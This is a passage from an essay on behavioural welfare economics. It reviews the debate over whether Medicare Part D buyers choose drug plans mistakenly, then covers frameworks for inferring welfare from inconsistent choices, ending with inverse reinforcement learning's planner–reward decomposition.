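Ketcham and colleagues reproduced the main estimates using Medicare's own records. Among 464,543 people in 2006, the premium coefficient was again about five times the out-of-pocket coefficient. When they grouped plans by the brand names that buyers see instead of by the insurers' contract numbers, the ratio fell to 3.7 and the coefficients on deductibles and cost sharing changed sign. Abaluck and Gruber then ran the model on the same records and found a ratio of about 4.6 and no sign changes with either grouping. They could not explain why their results differed from those of Ketcham and colleagues.

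Abaluck and Gruber reported in 2011 that people at the 10th and 85th percentiles of drug spending were equally likely to buy gap coverage, but the official records show shares of 5.7 percent and 23.3 percent. The original result probably came from random guesses about who held which plan, which would have spread the buyers too evenly across people with low and high drug spending. The insurer Humana had noticed the real pattern, since it reportedly lost $20 million on its full-coverage plan in 2006 because the buyers used so many drugs.

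Abaluck and Gruber concede that their figure "clearly overstated the argument", but they do not accept that people chose gap coverage well. Gap coverage would have saved money for 14.6 percent of enrollees, but only 22 percent of those enrollees bought it. The rest of them would have saved an average of $590. About half of the people who would have gained could have predicted it from their expected costs, and they were hardly more likely to buy the coverage. The corrected figure therefore shows that people pay some attention to their own drug needs, which was already implied by the model's above-zero weight on out-of-pocket costs.

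### Choices that no utility function can explain

Ketcham and colleagues looked for purchases that no reasonable utility function could explain, so that they didn't have to assume a particular one. One plan dominates another if it is at least as good in every respect that buyers care about and better in at least one. A well-informed person who likes more of every good feature never buys a dominated plan. If a buyer's plan is not dominated, some utility function that satisfies the basic axioms of choice can explain the purchase.

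The share of people who pass this test depends heavily on what the analyst lets them care about:

| What buyers may care about | Share who pass, 2006–2010 |
|---|---|
| Expected cost | 8% |
| Expected cost and variance | 27% |
| Expected cost, variance and Medicare's quality rating | 41% |
| Expected cost, variance and brand | 79% |

Abaluck and Gruber stopped at the second row. The critics think the fourth is right, because brands differ in service, pharmacy networks and paperwork, and people vary in which of these they care about.

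Abaluck and Gruber reply that the test becomes less able to detect mistakes as the list grows. Once brand is on the list, a United plan can never dominate a Humana plan, even if it would save the buyer thousands of dollars. The test can then detect only a wrong choice among plans of the same brand, and a brand typically offers just two or three.

By the critics' own figures, 80 percent of people passed in 2006, but 76 percent would have passed if everyone had picked at random within their brand. Forty-eight percent had chosen a brand that offered them no dominated plan, so they passed automatically. Of the other 52 percent, 62 percent avoided the dominated plans, which added 32 points to the pass rate. If they had picked at random, 54 percent would have avoided them.

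The test results were more favourable to buyers by 2010, when 82 percent passed. Picking at random within brands would have produced a pass rate of only about 64 percent. Ketcham and colleagues interpret this trend as learning, and found a similar improvement among 66-year-olds making their first full-year choice. Abaluck and Gruber object that the pass rate doesn't measure how much each dominated plan costs its buyer. They add that nearly a quarter of the people who could make this elementary mistake were still making it after four years.

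### What the brand would have to be worth

A purchase that passes the test only because of brand makes sense if the buyer valued the brand enough, so Ketcham and colleagues calculated how much she must have valued it. Suppose her plan costs $1,300 in total, another costs $1,290 and is slightly safer, and a third costs $1,000 and is as risky as hers. Their measure compares her plan with the most expensive of the cheaper plans that are no riskier, a difference of $10. Across all buyers, the median difference is $47 a year, a believable price for better service or a closer pharmacy.

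But she also turned down the $1,000 plan. Abaluck and Gruber point out that her choice makes sense only if some advantage of her plan over that one is worth at least $300 to her. When they compared people's plans with the cheapest plan that was no riskier, the advantage had to be worth a median of $166 and a mean of $246.

Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers (2016) defend the smaller figure in *Rejoinder to Abaluck and Gruber*. They argue that a cautious buyer might regard the $1,290 plan as her best alternative, and that they had defined their measure by comparison with the best alternative. They construct an example in which the brand's true value relative to the best alternative is $34, while their measure gives $20 and Abaluck and Gruber's gives $50. But the brand in the example is worth $61 relative to the cheapest plan, so Abaluck and Gruber's figure is still a valid minimum for the comparison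 they make. The larger figure is the relevant one because a good choice has to beat every plan the buyer rejected.

The rejoinder puts the median between $47 and $138. The higher figure is the critics' own estimate of Abaluck and Gruber's measure, and the rejoinder notes that even $138 is less than a tenth of what the average enrollee spends. This is a reasonable defence of the typical buyer, but it is weaker for the more than 5 percent of people who, according to Abaluck and Gruber, could have saved over $1,000 in 2006.

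Data can partly settle whether brands are worth such sums. Ketcham and colleagues cite a 2006 survey in which 90 percent of enrollees called the company's reputation important to their choice, and 84 percent said the same of having their preferred pharmacy in the network. Abaluck and Gruber tried to measure, one at a time, the possible reasons for preferring a brand. Their estimates of enrollees' losses barely changed when they dropped everyone who ordered drugs by mail, then added the share of pharmacies that each brand covers, and then added the share of a person's drugs that would need prior authorisation.

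The pharmacy test could easily have missed a real preference, because its standard error is almost five times the coefficient. A brand's average coverage is also a poor guide to whether it includes the one pharmacy that a particular buyer uses.

### Encrypted letters, regions and predictions

One of the critics' tests uses features that buyers could not have seen. Each plan in the research files has a three-character code generated by encryption. Ketcham and colleagues counted how often each character appeared in a plan's code and added the counts to the model as placebos. All of them had statistically significant effects. Taken literally, the estimates imply that buyers would pay $106 to replace two r's in the code with two x's, but only $15 to reduce the deductible from $250 to zero. Since the estimated preference for certain letters is spurious, the estimated preference for low deductibles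 may be just as spurious.

Abaluck and Gruber answer that nobody knows how Medicare's contractor made the codes, and that the codes might reflect something real, such as the order in which plans applied. They also object to the scale of the effects. In their version, changing one character of a code is worth between −$71 and $31, while removing the deductible is worth $287 and full gap coverage is worth $351. Ketcham and colleagues respond that this compares the smallest possible change in a code with very large changes in a plan.

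The two teams even disagree about which letter is worth more. An x is worth $53 more than an r in the critics' estimates and $89 less in Abaluck and Gruber's. So the letter estimates probably reflect whatever each version of the model leaves out. Statistical significance alone means little here, because there are hundreds of thousands of buyers but only around 40 plans in a region, and almost any label attached to plans will correlate by chance with their popularity.

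The placebos do show that something is missing from the model. In 2011, Abaluck and Gruber claimed to include all the public information that buyers might use. In their reply, they claim only that whatever they omitted is unrelated to the features they included. If that is true, the coefficients on real features are sound, but Ketcham and colleagues note that nobody can test this claim.

Regional differences raise another doubt. Medicare divides the country into regions with separate menus of plans, and Ketcham and colleagues estimated the model in 32 of them. In the 24 regions where the premium coefficient was reliably negative, its ratio to the out-of-pocket coefficient ranged from 1.1 around Minnesota to 12.3 in Massachusetts and its neighbours. If the ratio measures confusion, buyers in the Massachusetts region must be far more confused than buyers in the Minnesota region. The number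 of plans, the average age of buyers and the rate of dementia did not explain the differences.

Abaluck and Gruber repeated the exercise in 31 regions and called the results remarkably stable. People reacted more strongly to premiums in every region, and the average loss was between $240 and $340 in 27 of them. But Ketcham and colleagues calculate from the same table that the ratio ranges from 2 to 31.

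Almost all of this variation comes from the premium coefficient, which is −0.39 in Arkansas and −4.04 in New Jersey, while the out-of-pocket coefficient stays between −0.13 and −0.26. Abaluck and Gruber use the premium coefficient as the value of a dollar and suggest that it may vary with wealth and the plans on offer, but it is hard to explain a tenfold difference between two states with those factors. The finding that people underweight out-of-pocket costs looks robust, though the size of the ratio seems unreliable.

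Finally, Ketcham and colleagues compared the model with a restricted version in which nobody makes the three mistakes. For every pair of regions, they estimated both models in one region and predicted choices in the other. The restricted model did as well or better on 12 of 14 measures, such as the share of people with gap coverage and the median person's spending.

Those measures are totals, and Abaluck and Gruber say that their model's advantage is in predicting which people buy gap coverage or overspend. In their comparison, their model's predictions of each plan's market share were off by an average of 12.0 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for the restricted model. Their model also assigned a probability of 8.0 percent to the plan a person chose, compared with 4.5 percent for the restricted model. When Ketcham and colleagues reran this last comparison with their own cost calculator,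 the restricted model did better, assigning the chosen plan a probability of 14.4 percent, compared with 12.3 percent for Abaluck and Gruber's model.

The comparison between the models is close, and the winner depends on which calculator is used, so the result is weak evidence. Even a clear winner would not settle the question of welfare. Abaluck and Gruber explain that the restricted model reproduces the overspending in the data by making choices more random. Whether people lose by choosing at random depends on what the randomness represents.

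### Unexplained choices and the size of the loss

Two parts of the model describe choices without explaining them. Brand effects measure how popular each brand is after accounting for its plans' costs and features. The random term, or logit error, captures the remaining variation in choices. An analyst who calculates welfare has to decide whether to count each as a preference or a mistake.

The decision changes the estimated loss in the example of plans A and B. If the random term is all mistake, the 56 buyers in every 100 who choose A lose $200 each, an average of $112 across all 100.

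Now suppose the random term is all preference. Then 26 buyers would still choose A if they weighed both costs correctly, because their unseen reasons for liking it are worth more than $200 to them. They lose nothing. The other 30 buy A only because they underweight out-of-pocket costs. They lose an average of $127 each, since for many of them an unseen liking for A offsets part of the $200. The average loss over all 100 buyers falls to $38.

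Ketcham and colleagues give the general formula for this second case. With the same symbols as in the formula for the value of a menu, the average loss in dollars is

$$\frac{1}{|\beta_0|}\left[\ln\frac{\sum_k e^{V^*_k}}{\sum_k e^{V_k}} - \sum_j P(j)\,(V^*_j - V_j)\right],$$

where $\beta_0$ is the premium coefficient per dollar. If choice utility and welfare utility coincide, both terms in the brackets are zero. However erratic people's choices look, the loss is then zero too, because this formula treats every unexplained choice as a good one.

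In the Medicare data the random term makes about as much difference as in the example. When Ketcham and colleagues replicated the original model, they found a loss of 27.8 percent of costs if the random term is a mistake and 9.2 percent if it is a preference. Both figures count brand effects as preferences. The rejoinder and the reply together give the full set of combinations:

| What counts as preference | Abaluck and Gruber | Ketcham and colleagues, contract numbers | Ketcham and colleagues, brand names |
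|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20% | 28% | 29% |
| Brand effects only | 24% | 28% | 39% |
| Random term only | 16% | 20% | 26% |
| Both | 9% | 9% | 7% |

Abaluck and Gruber prefer the first row, where their exact estimate of the loss is 19.6 percent, or $272 a year. In the last row, their estimate is 9.4 percent, or $134, and the critics' corresponding estimate is $125. So when both sides count everything unexplained as preference, they agree closely on how much people lose from the three mistakes named in the 2011 paper.

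The second row looks odd because counting brand effects as preferences can increase the loss. Abaluck and Gruber explain that if half the population buys one brand, the model assigns that brand a very high value, so everyone who bought another brand seems to have missed out. They think it more likely that people pick a popular brand because they can't work out the costs. Ketcham and colleagues reply that counting brand effects as preferences can increase or reduce the loss, depending on how the analyst defines a brand.

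Ketcham and colleagues also show how much the random term alone can contribute to the estimated loss. When they counted it as a mistake in the restricted model, in which nobody makes any of the three mistakes, the loss came to 139.5 percent of costs. This is partly because the premium coefficient in this model is only a quarter as large, so dividing by it inflates the dollar value of everything else, including brands. Still, treating the unexplained part of choice as error needs a strong justification when the method yields its largest losses for people who are assumed to weigh costs correctly.

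Abaluck and Gruber argue that randomness causes large losses only where plans differ greatly in cost, and that none of the quality measures they tried explains why people chose the expensive plans in this case. They add that 73 percent of seniors, and more than 90 percent of doctors and pharmacists, found the drug benefit too complicated. Ketcham and colleagues reply that this treats the analyst as all-knowing, because what a buyer knows about her own needs counts only if the analyst has measured it.

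Each convention assumes an answer to the question in dispute. Treating the random term as error counts the woman's preference for her local pharmacy as a mistake, while treating it as preference assumes that nobody picks a plan carelessly. Abaluck and Gruber concede that the choice of convention is "quantitatively important", and by their own figures it accounts for about half the loss. The 27 percent in the 2011 abstract therefore depends on a judgement that the paper barely discussed. A loss of around 9 percent remains even if brand choices and unexplained choices are all treated as real preferences, though that estimate still relies on the calculator and the three restrictions. The critics do not claim that everyone chooses well or that nobody would benefit from help.

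### Employees who chose dominated plans

In some settings the analyst can identify a mistake without assuming a utility function or taking a view about brands. *Evaluating Consumers’ Choices of Medicare Part D Plans* (Keane, Ketcham and colleagues, 2018) describes one that Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor studied in *Choose to Lose* (2017). A private firm offered its employees a large menu of health plans from a single insurer. The plans differed in only four financial characteristics, so no employee could prefer one for its doctors or its service, yet 55 percent of employees chose a dominated plan.

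A hypothetical example shows how strong such evidence can be. Suppose two health insurance plans are identical except that one has a $1,000 deductible, while the other has a $500 deductible and costs $600 more in premiums. The lower deductible saves the buyer at most $500, so the second plan leaves her at least $100 worse off however much care she needs. Neither caution nor private knowledge about her health can justify choosing it. The choice could be justified only if she would struggle to find $1,000 at once, and then she would be paying at least $100, or $600 in a year when she needs no care, to avoid a bill she may never receive.

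The employees who were older, poorer, female or in worse health were more likely to choose dominated plans, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that apparent mistakes are mostly the analyst's. The employees' choices don't show how common mistakes are in Medicare, where menus seldom allow such a clean comparison and buyers may have real reasons that the analyst can't see. But they undermine the assumption that an apparent mistake should always be presumed to have a good reason, because more than half of the employees chose a plan that no unseen reason could justify.

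### A model with several kinds of buyer

Keane and colleagues try to combine the two approaches. The team includes Ketcham and Kuminoff, who wrote the 2016 comment but now join in calling it "untenable" to assume that choices fully reveal preferences in a market this complex. The team criticizes the original model for giving everyone the same coefficients. If most people weigh costs correctly and a minority ignores out-of-pocket costs, a single set of coefficients will make the whole population appear to underweight those costs.

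Their model divides people into types and lets tastes vary within each type. They applied it to 1.87 million plan choices that 525,112 people made between 2006 and 2010, and found that three types described the data well. "Rational" buyers give premiums and expected out-of-pocket costs equal weight. A second type estimates out-of-pocket costs correctly but gives premiums too much weight. The third, "confused" type responds to features such as the deductible that should not matter once costs are known. The model estimates the probability that a person belongs to each type.

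People with Alzheimer's disease or depression are more likely to belong to the confused type. This supports reading the violations as mistakes, since there is no obvious reason why a missing variable such as pharmacy location would affect these people more. Abaluck and Gruber had found little connection between dementia and the quality of choices, but they looked for differences in average coefficients.

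Keane and colleagues also refuse to treat the random term as all preference or all mistake. They split it in three steps:

1. For each person, they simulate many values of the random terms that would have led her to the plan she chose, and average them.
2. They measure how much of these averages a plan's brand can explain, and count that part as taste.
3. They count the rest as error and leave it out of welfare.

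If many people choose a brand more often than its costs would predict, the method attributes the difference to qualities missing from the data. If one person picks a plan for no reason that others share, the method treats the choice as a mistake. This is a sensible compromise, but it can misclassify choices in both directions. A brand that is popular because of its advertising is treated as having higher quality, while a woman who picks a plan for the pharmacy on her street, worth $250 to her and nothing to people elsewhere, is still counted as making an error. Keane and colleagues suggest that analysts could let the value of a brand vary with a buyer's characteristics, which would reduce the second problem.

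They must also decide what is good for the confused buyers, whose choices do not reveal it. They assume that confused and rational buyers have the same range of underlying tastes. They admit that counterexamples are easy to find. For example, an early diagnosis of Alzheimer's might make someone more averse to risk. Like equal weighting, this assumption restricts preferences, but its content comes from other people's choices.

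### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides need evidence about why people choose expensive plans. More purchase records would not help much, because both sides already analyse the same purchases and agree on most of the numbers. Ketcham and colleagues propose testing what buyers know about the market, and have linked survey answers to Medicare records to do so. Abaluck and Gruber suggest telling people which plan would cost them least and seeing whether they choose it.

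Jeffrey Kling and colleagues had already tried giving people such information. According to Abaluck and Gruber, some people switched plans, but fewer than their model predicts for fully informed buyers. Those who stayed may have ignored the information, suspected that a cheaper plan had a hidden flaw, or valued something about their current plan. An experiment could separate these reasons by checking that people understood the savings, giving them details of each plan's service and pharmacies, and asking those who still refused to switch what they would miss. If they named real differences that could plausibly be worth the savings they gave up, the critics would be right that these people's choices were not mistakes.

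The most direct evidence would come from people who change plans because their insurer withdraws the old one. Abaluck and Gruber ask whether such people regret the change or are pleased to have saved money. Researchers could interview a woman who had spent a year in a $1,000 plan after her $1,300 plan was withdrawn, and ask whether she would pay $300 more to have the old one back. Watching whether people switch back would not be enough, since most people stay in whatever plan they have.

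## The view that undistorted choices should set the standard

Abaluck and Gruber judge purchases by what they think a sensible buyer would want, and their critics presume that most buyers had good reasons. A third approach is to look at what people choose when they understand their options. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) propose that the analyst first discard the choices a person made under a demonstrable misunderstanding. The analyst then ranks option x above option y only if, in the remaining choices, the person never chooses y when x is available.

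The rule doesn't assume that people have fixed preferences, and in a later restatement Bernheim doubts that they do. He thinks people weigh the good and bad sides of an option only when they have to choose, and that the weights can depend on what the situation brings to mind. If so, a person who understands two plans perfectly well may choose A on Monday and B on Tuesday without being mistaken on either day.

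### When a choice counts as a mistake

Economists often define a mistake as a choice that goes against a person's true preferences, and then infer those preferences from the choices that were not mistakes. Bernheim avoids this circularity by defining a choice as mistaken if the person misread her options or their consequences, given the information she had, and if she would choose something else in a setting where she read them correctly.

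The woman who bought plan A ($300 premium, $700 expected out-of-pocket cost) over plan B ($400 for each) misread her options if she thought the premium was all she would pay. Buying A was a mistake if she picks B once someone explains the pharmacy bills. If she still picks A, it wasn't a mistake, even though she bought it for a bad reason.

Regret alone would not prove a mistake. She might say "I wish I had bought B" only because she had an unlucky year. "I didn't know I would have to pay at the pharmacy" would suggest a misunderstanding, which a short quiz before the purchase could have revealed. The analyst needs to know that she misunderstood and what she chooses once she understands, but not exactly what she believed.

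This definition takes what people want for its own sake as given and treats only their beliefs about how to get it as open to error. Nobody wants an insurance plan for its own sake, so buying plan A always depends on such beliefs.

The standard of proof is high, and well-known work fails to meet it. *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) describes a study of sales taxes by Raj Chetty, Adam Looney and Kory Kroft. American shops usually leave the tax off the price tag and add it at the till, and shoppers react less to the tax than to an equal change in the posted price. The three economists treat the reaction to posted prices as undistorted and use it to measure welfare. Bernheim objects that their own survey found shoppers knew about the taxes. Perhaps people feel differently about paying the government than about paying the shop,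 in which case neither reaction has to be an error.

Abaluck and Gruber similarly take the premium coefficient as the true value of a dollar. To satisfy Bernheim, they would have to show that buyers misunderstand their out-of-pocket costs, for instance by asking buyers to estimate next year's pharmacy bill under each plan.

### How the ranking becomes incomplete

Add a plan C, which is like A but has a premium of $350. Suppose a website lists the plans either by premium or by expected total cost, and that the woman chooses as follows:

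| Plans on offer | Her choice when sorted by premium | Her choice when sorted by total cost |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A | B |
| A and C | A | A |
| B and C | B | B |
| A, B and C | A | B |

The order of the list is a frame, a feature of the situation that affects what she chooses but she doesn't care about in itself. She never chooses C when A or B is available, so both rank above C. But she sometimes chooses A over B and sometimes B over A, so neither ranks above the other. An analyst can tell her that leaving plan C would make her better off but can't tell her whether to leave A for B.

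Suppose a quiz shows that she mistook the premium for the whole cost when the list was sorted by premium. The analyst then discards the middle column and ranks B above A. If the quiz shows that she understood the costs both times, the ranking stays incomplete. Abaluck and Gruber would rank B above A in either case, because B costs $200 less.

Adding a choice can make the ranking less complete but never more complete, and the reverse holds for discarding one. Asking the woman which of her two choices she stands by therefore doesn't help much, because her answer is one more choice, made in another frame, and Bernheim and Rangel see no reason to give it special authority.

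The ranking cannot be circular, however inconsistent a person's choices are, provided the analyst knows what she would choose from every menu. If A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, she could choose none of the three when offered them all, because she never takes an option when the one ranked above it is available. But she has to choose something, so the circle is impossible.

An analyst can also measure the ambiguity in dollars. Suppose that when the list is sorted by premium, the buyer weighs a dollar of premium five times as heavily as a dollar of out-of-pocket cost. She then treats plan A like a premium of 300 + 700/5 = $440 and plan B like one of 400 + 400/5 = $480, so she would need a $40 discount to accept B. When the list is sorted by total cost, she would pay up to $200 to have B instead of A. If the analyst counts both sets of choices, moving her from A to B changes her welfare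 by something between −$40 and $200. A government that moved her to B and also cut B's premium by $50 would make her better off according to either set of choices.

Bernheim proves that this is the only ranking that satisfies three conditions. It must contain no cycles, it must put x above y if she never chooses y when x is available, and it must never imply that a choice kept in the first step was a mistake. Because of the third condition, once the analyst has decided which choices to keep, no further evidence about welfare can overrule them. Every disagreement about what is good for her therefore becomes a disagreement about which choices to discard.

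The word "never" is also hard to apply to real data. In the logit model, even buyers who weigh both costs correctly pick A over B about a quarter of the time. If the analyst keeps even one such purchase, A and B become incomparable. Bernheim and Rangel show that their ranking approaches the standard one as people's departures from consistent choice become small. This result helps with people who waver between two nearly equal plans, but not with people who waver between plans $200 apart. An analyst of Medicare purchases would have to decide how rare a choice must be before it stops counting, and the theory provides no threshold.

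An incomplete ranking can still answer a practical question. Bernheim, Andrey Fradkin and Igor Popov studied the default contribution rates of American workplace pensions (401(k) plans). Workers behave as if changing the default were extremely costly, and that cost may be real or a symptom of confusion. According to Bernheim, the best default depends surprisingly little on which choices the analyst keeps, because only workers who change the default would bear the cost, and they behave as if it were fairly low.

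### People whose choices do not depend on the frame

Bernheim and Rangel set aside suspect choices. Goldin and Reck (2020), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, start instead from the people who choose the same thing in every frame, and illustrate their method with automatic enrolment in pension plans.

Suppose 40 percent of workers join a pension plan when they have to sign up, and 85 percent of similar workers stay in it when their employer enrols them automatically and lets them leave. If nobody rejects an option just because it is the default, 40 percent would join under either system and 15 percent would stay out under either. The other 45 percent would follow whichever default the employer sets.

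Of the 55 percent of workers who choose consistently, 73 percent (40/55) want the pension. The other 45 percent follow the default, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they want it. The share of the whole workforce that wants the pension could therefore be anywhere from 40 percent, if none of them do, to 85 percent, if all of them do. To narrow this range to 73 percent, the analyst has to assume that people who follow the default have the same tastes, on average, as people who don't.

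That assumption could easily be false. Goldin and Reck stress that to recover the preferences of the whole population, the analyst must know how preferences relate to sensitivity to the frame. Suppose half of the workers are young, and that 10 percent of the young join when they have to sign up and 80 percent stay in when enrolled automatically. For older workers the shares are 70 and 90 percent. The totals are the same as before, but now only a third of the consistent young workers want the pension, compared with 87.5 percent of the consistent older ones. Since most of the people who follow the default are young, the estimate for the whole workforce falls from 73 to 60 percent. An analyst can correct for age because the employer records it, but unrecorded differences in taste would bias the estimate just as much.

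A person can also choose consistently and still be mistaken. Someone who believes the premium is the whole cost of a drug plan will buy plan A however the website sorts the list. Consistent choices are therefore a good guide to a person's welfare only if at least one of the frames would have corrected such an error.

### Letters, quizzes and informed proxies

A researcher can also create better conditions and watch what people do. In the experiment reported in *Comparison Friction* (Kling, Mullainathan and colleagues, 2011), some Medicare enrollees received a letter that compared what plans would cost them personally. This information was already easy to obtain, but according to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, only 18 percent of people nationally had ever reviewed a personalised comparison.

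Between 2006 and 2007, 28 percent of the people who got the letter changed plans, compared with 17 percent of the comparison group. The letter recipients' predicted costs fell by an average of about $100 a year, or roughly 5 percent. If the additional switchers, 11 percent of recipients, account for the whole saving, they saved about $900 each (100/0.11). The true figure is probably lower, because the letter may also have helped people who would have switched anyway choose better plans.

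Chance decided who got the letter, so the two groups should want the same things on average, and different tastes can't explain their different choices. The result is good evidence that the old plan was a mistake for people who switched because of the letter. It is much less informative about the 72 percent who stayed, since some of them may never have read the letter.

A letter about costs might also push people towards cheap plans without helping them to understand anything. Bernheim describes an experiment on financial education, run with Sandro Ambuehl and Annamaria Lusardi, designed to detect this problem. They asked people to value pairs of equivalent investments, one described simply and the other in a more complicated way. In Bernheim's example, one investment earns 6 percent a day on $10, compounded daily for 15 days, and the other pays $24 after 15 days. The first also pays almost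 exactly $24, since 10 × 1.06¹⁵ ≈ 24, but someone who forgets about compounding will expect it to pay only $19.

Suppose a person will pay up to $18 for the plainly described investment but only $14 for the other. If the other is priced at $15, she turns down something worth $18 to her and misses a $3 gain. The most she can lose through misunderstanding is $4, the gap between her two valuations. The researchers can therefore measure the harm without deciding how patient she ought to be.

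A course on compound interest greatly improved people's scores on a test of the subject. They also raised their offers for the complicated investments, as they should have on average, but their decisions were no better overall. The motivational parts of the course had changed their behaviour, and people raised their offers whether or not they had undervalued the investment before. The course would have seemed successful if judged only by knowledge and average behaviour. The Medicare letters also changed people's choices in the expected direction, but the savings alone don't show that the right people changed their choices.

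Another design measures what people know without changing it. Handel and Kolstad's *Health Insurance for Humans* does this with a survey of employees. An invented example shows why the answers matter. Suppose a comprehensive plan costs an employee $500 more a year on average than a high-deductible plan and removes a risk with a standard deviation of $1,500. If she buys it only to avoid risk, the mean-variance formula requires ½ × γ × 1,500² to be at least 500, so her risk-aversion coefficient γ is at least 0.00044.

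Now suppose the survey shows that she wrongly thinks the other plan excludes her doctor, and that keeping the doctor is worth $400 to her. Risk then has to account for only $100 of the extra cost, and the minimum coefficient falls to 0.00009. At the higher coefficient, moving her to the high-deductible plan would leave her no better or worse off, since the added risk would offset the $500 she saved. At the lower one, she would gain $400. Her purchase alone is consistent with either conclusion, so deciding between them requires asking what she believes about her doctor.

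Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers use informed Medicare enrollees as proxies for misinformed ones. They combine survey answers with enrolment records to identify people who seem to know how the market works, and treat their choices as a guide to what similar but misinformed people would want. Bernheim and Rangel had suggested such proxies for people with dementia, whose own choices might all be suspect. Like Goldin and Reck, Ketcham, Kuminoff and Powers infer some people's preferences from other people's choices, but they select those other people for knowledge rather than consistency. This inference needs the same kind of assumption about tastes as Goldin and Reck's.

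The assumption that informed people are good proxies for misinformed people is doubtful because people usually have a reason for being informed. Someone who takes eight drugs has more to gain from studying the plans than someone who takes none, and someone who enjoys saving money will study them more closely than someone who dislikes thinking about it. Analysts can compare people with the same prescriptions, but Medicare doesn't record who enjoys saving money. They can test the assumption by sending an informational letter to randomly chosen people. If previously misinformed people who read and understand the letter then choose as informed people do, the informed are probably good proxies.

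None of these designs shows what would happen if everyone became informed at once. Rees-Jones describes an earlier study by Handel, in which employees of a large American firm behaved as if they would switch health plans only to gain more than about $2,000. Some stayed in a plan even after another became better in every circumstance. Handel treated most of this reluctance as a mistake and simulated reducing it. Employees were much better off when premiums were held fixed. When he let premiums adjust, people who were cheaper to insure left some of the plans, which raised premiums there and led more people to leave, and overall welfare fell. An informed choice between A and B reveals which is better for the buyer at today's prices, but those prices may depend on other people's mistakes.

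### Software and considered judgement

People rarely have a neutral expert to explain every option. In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues (2025) propose that software could do this instead. They want it to bring people closer to the decision they would make if they had carefully considered all the information available at the time. They call this decision a reflective equilibrium, a term they borrow from the philosopher John Rawls and apply far more widely than he did.

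In their notation, $X$ stands for a person's tastes and circumstances, $D(X)$ is what she actually chooses and $D^*(X)$ is her considered choice. Her error is

$$\varepsilon(X) = D(X) - D^*(X).$$

Ordinary revealed preference assumes that this error is close to zero. A policy that nudges everyone to save more relies on the error having the same sign for all or most people. A recommender system that suggests what similar customers bought relies on their errors cancelling out. If most buyers neglect pharmacy bills, such a system will recommend plan A to the next customer, repeating their mistake. Ludwig and colleagues want to allow for large errors that differ from person to person.

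Supporters of this view have a favourite precedent that did not involve an algorithm, a pension programme called Save More Tomorrow. As part of the programme, Richard Thaler and Shlomo Benartzi offered employees a meeting with a financial consultant, and 286 of the 315 they approached were interested. Of those who met him, 28 percent raised their contributions at once, 56 percent committed to an increase at their next pay rise and 16 percent did neither, differences that a single default would have overridden.

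There is little evidence so far that software can do the same. Ludwig and colleagues had a language model rewrite the terms of two credit cards in plain English, which made them clearer, but did not test whether people who read the new version chose better cards. In the Oregon trial of software that recommends plans, employees tended to avoid the recommendations.

Any such tool also needs a measure of success, because changing someone's choice may move her further from her considered judgement. Ludwig and colleagues suggest testing whether decisions are stable. After the software has helped people choose, its designers would give a small random sample of them more suggestions and different ways of looking at the decision. A woman who had settled on plan B might see an argument for A, or the same plans in another order. If she doesn't change her mind, that is some evidence she has reached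 her considered judgement. They also suggest using what psychologists know about biases. For example, a doctor who has just seen a dozen positive cases in a row may expect the next to be negative, so a diagnosis made after a mixture of cases is more trustworthy.

They call the stability test imperfect, and it can fail in both directions. A woman who trusts the software completely will stick to its advice even when it is bad, so a persuasive adviser would do well on the test. A woman who finds two plans almost equally good may fail the test by switching at the slightest suggestion, even though she loses nothing by it. Varying the software's first recommendation at random would reveal more. If people with similar needs end up with the same plan whether the software first suggested A or B, that suggestion probably did not determine their choice. They should also be able to explain what the plan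 will cost them.

### Who counts as informed

All of these methods require someone to decide what an informed person knows, and that decision can determine the result. A quiz for buyers of plan A might cover only whether they will have to pay at the pharmacy, or it might also cover the size of the deductible or the chance that they will need an expensive new drug next year. As the quiz gets harder, fewer people pass, and those who do are less like everyone else. Developers who rely on better-informed people to rate a language model's answers have to make a similar decision.

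A quiz can't test some of the relevant knowledge. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Sunstein, 2020) describes a hypothetical car buyer who turns down a $75 safety package that includes a rear-view camera. She may know exactly what the camera does and still not know how much she would like having it. Similarly, a retired woman who has never faced a large pharmacy bill can know the odds of getting one without knowing how much it would worry her.

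The analyst also has to decide what a person is choosing between, and this decision brings back the restrictions on preferences that the approach was meant to avoid. If the analyst describes a plan by its total cost, the split between premium and pharmacy bills is only a matter of presentation, so a dollar of either has to count equally. If the analyst describes a plan by its cost in each month, the split is a real feature of the plan, and an informed person may care about it. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that analysts may disagree about what counts as presentation, but say that their method at least shows where the analysts disagree.

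The approach does restrict preferences, but less than Abaluck and Gruber do, and more of its assumptions can be checked. Whether a buyer knows about her deductible is a question of fact. An analyst who follows Bernheim can let her decide whether she should still care about the deductible after counting its cost, which is not a factual question. However, the analyst sometimes has no answer. If informed buyers still split between A and B, Bernheim and Rangel can say only that informed people disagree, while Abaluck and Gruber can still say who lost $200.

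Sunstein thinks regulators should presume that people who are well informed and free of bias know what is good for them, but should abandon that presumption when there is strong evidence against it, for instance if people are risking an early death for very little in return. He also thinks regulators hardly ever deal with choices of things people want for their own sake. People choose cars, foods and insurance plans for the results they expect, and those expectations can be wrong.

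Bernheim considers a more radical version of this worry, in which errors distort every judgement people make about how to get what they want. No sound choices would then remain, and the principle of respecting choice would have nothing to apply to. He replies that behavioural research has mostly found errors in limited areas, so an analyst can usually find some setting in which a person chooses without the distortion. If no such setting exists, he thinks we should ask whether the analyst has invented the supposed true preference.

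## The view that choices do not contain recoverable values

An analyst who relies on undistorted choices must be able to recognise distorted ones. The most pessimistic view is that nobody can ever learn to do this from behaviour. One reason is that people may have settled values that nobody can identify, because too many combinations of values and errors fit what they do. A separate reason is that people may have no settled values, in which case correcting their errors would not reveal any definite values.

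### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the doubt about identification a mathematical form. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a family of AI methods that infer what a person wants from what she does. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function $R$ assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each action in each situation, according to how much she wants it. The planner $p$ turns the reward function into behaviour, and contains all her good reasoning and all her biases. Her behaviour, or policy $\pi$, is the action she takes in each situation:

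$$p(R) = \pi.$$

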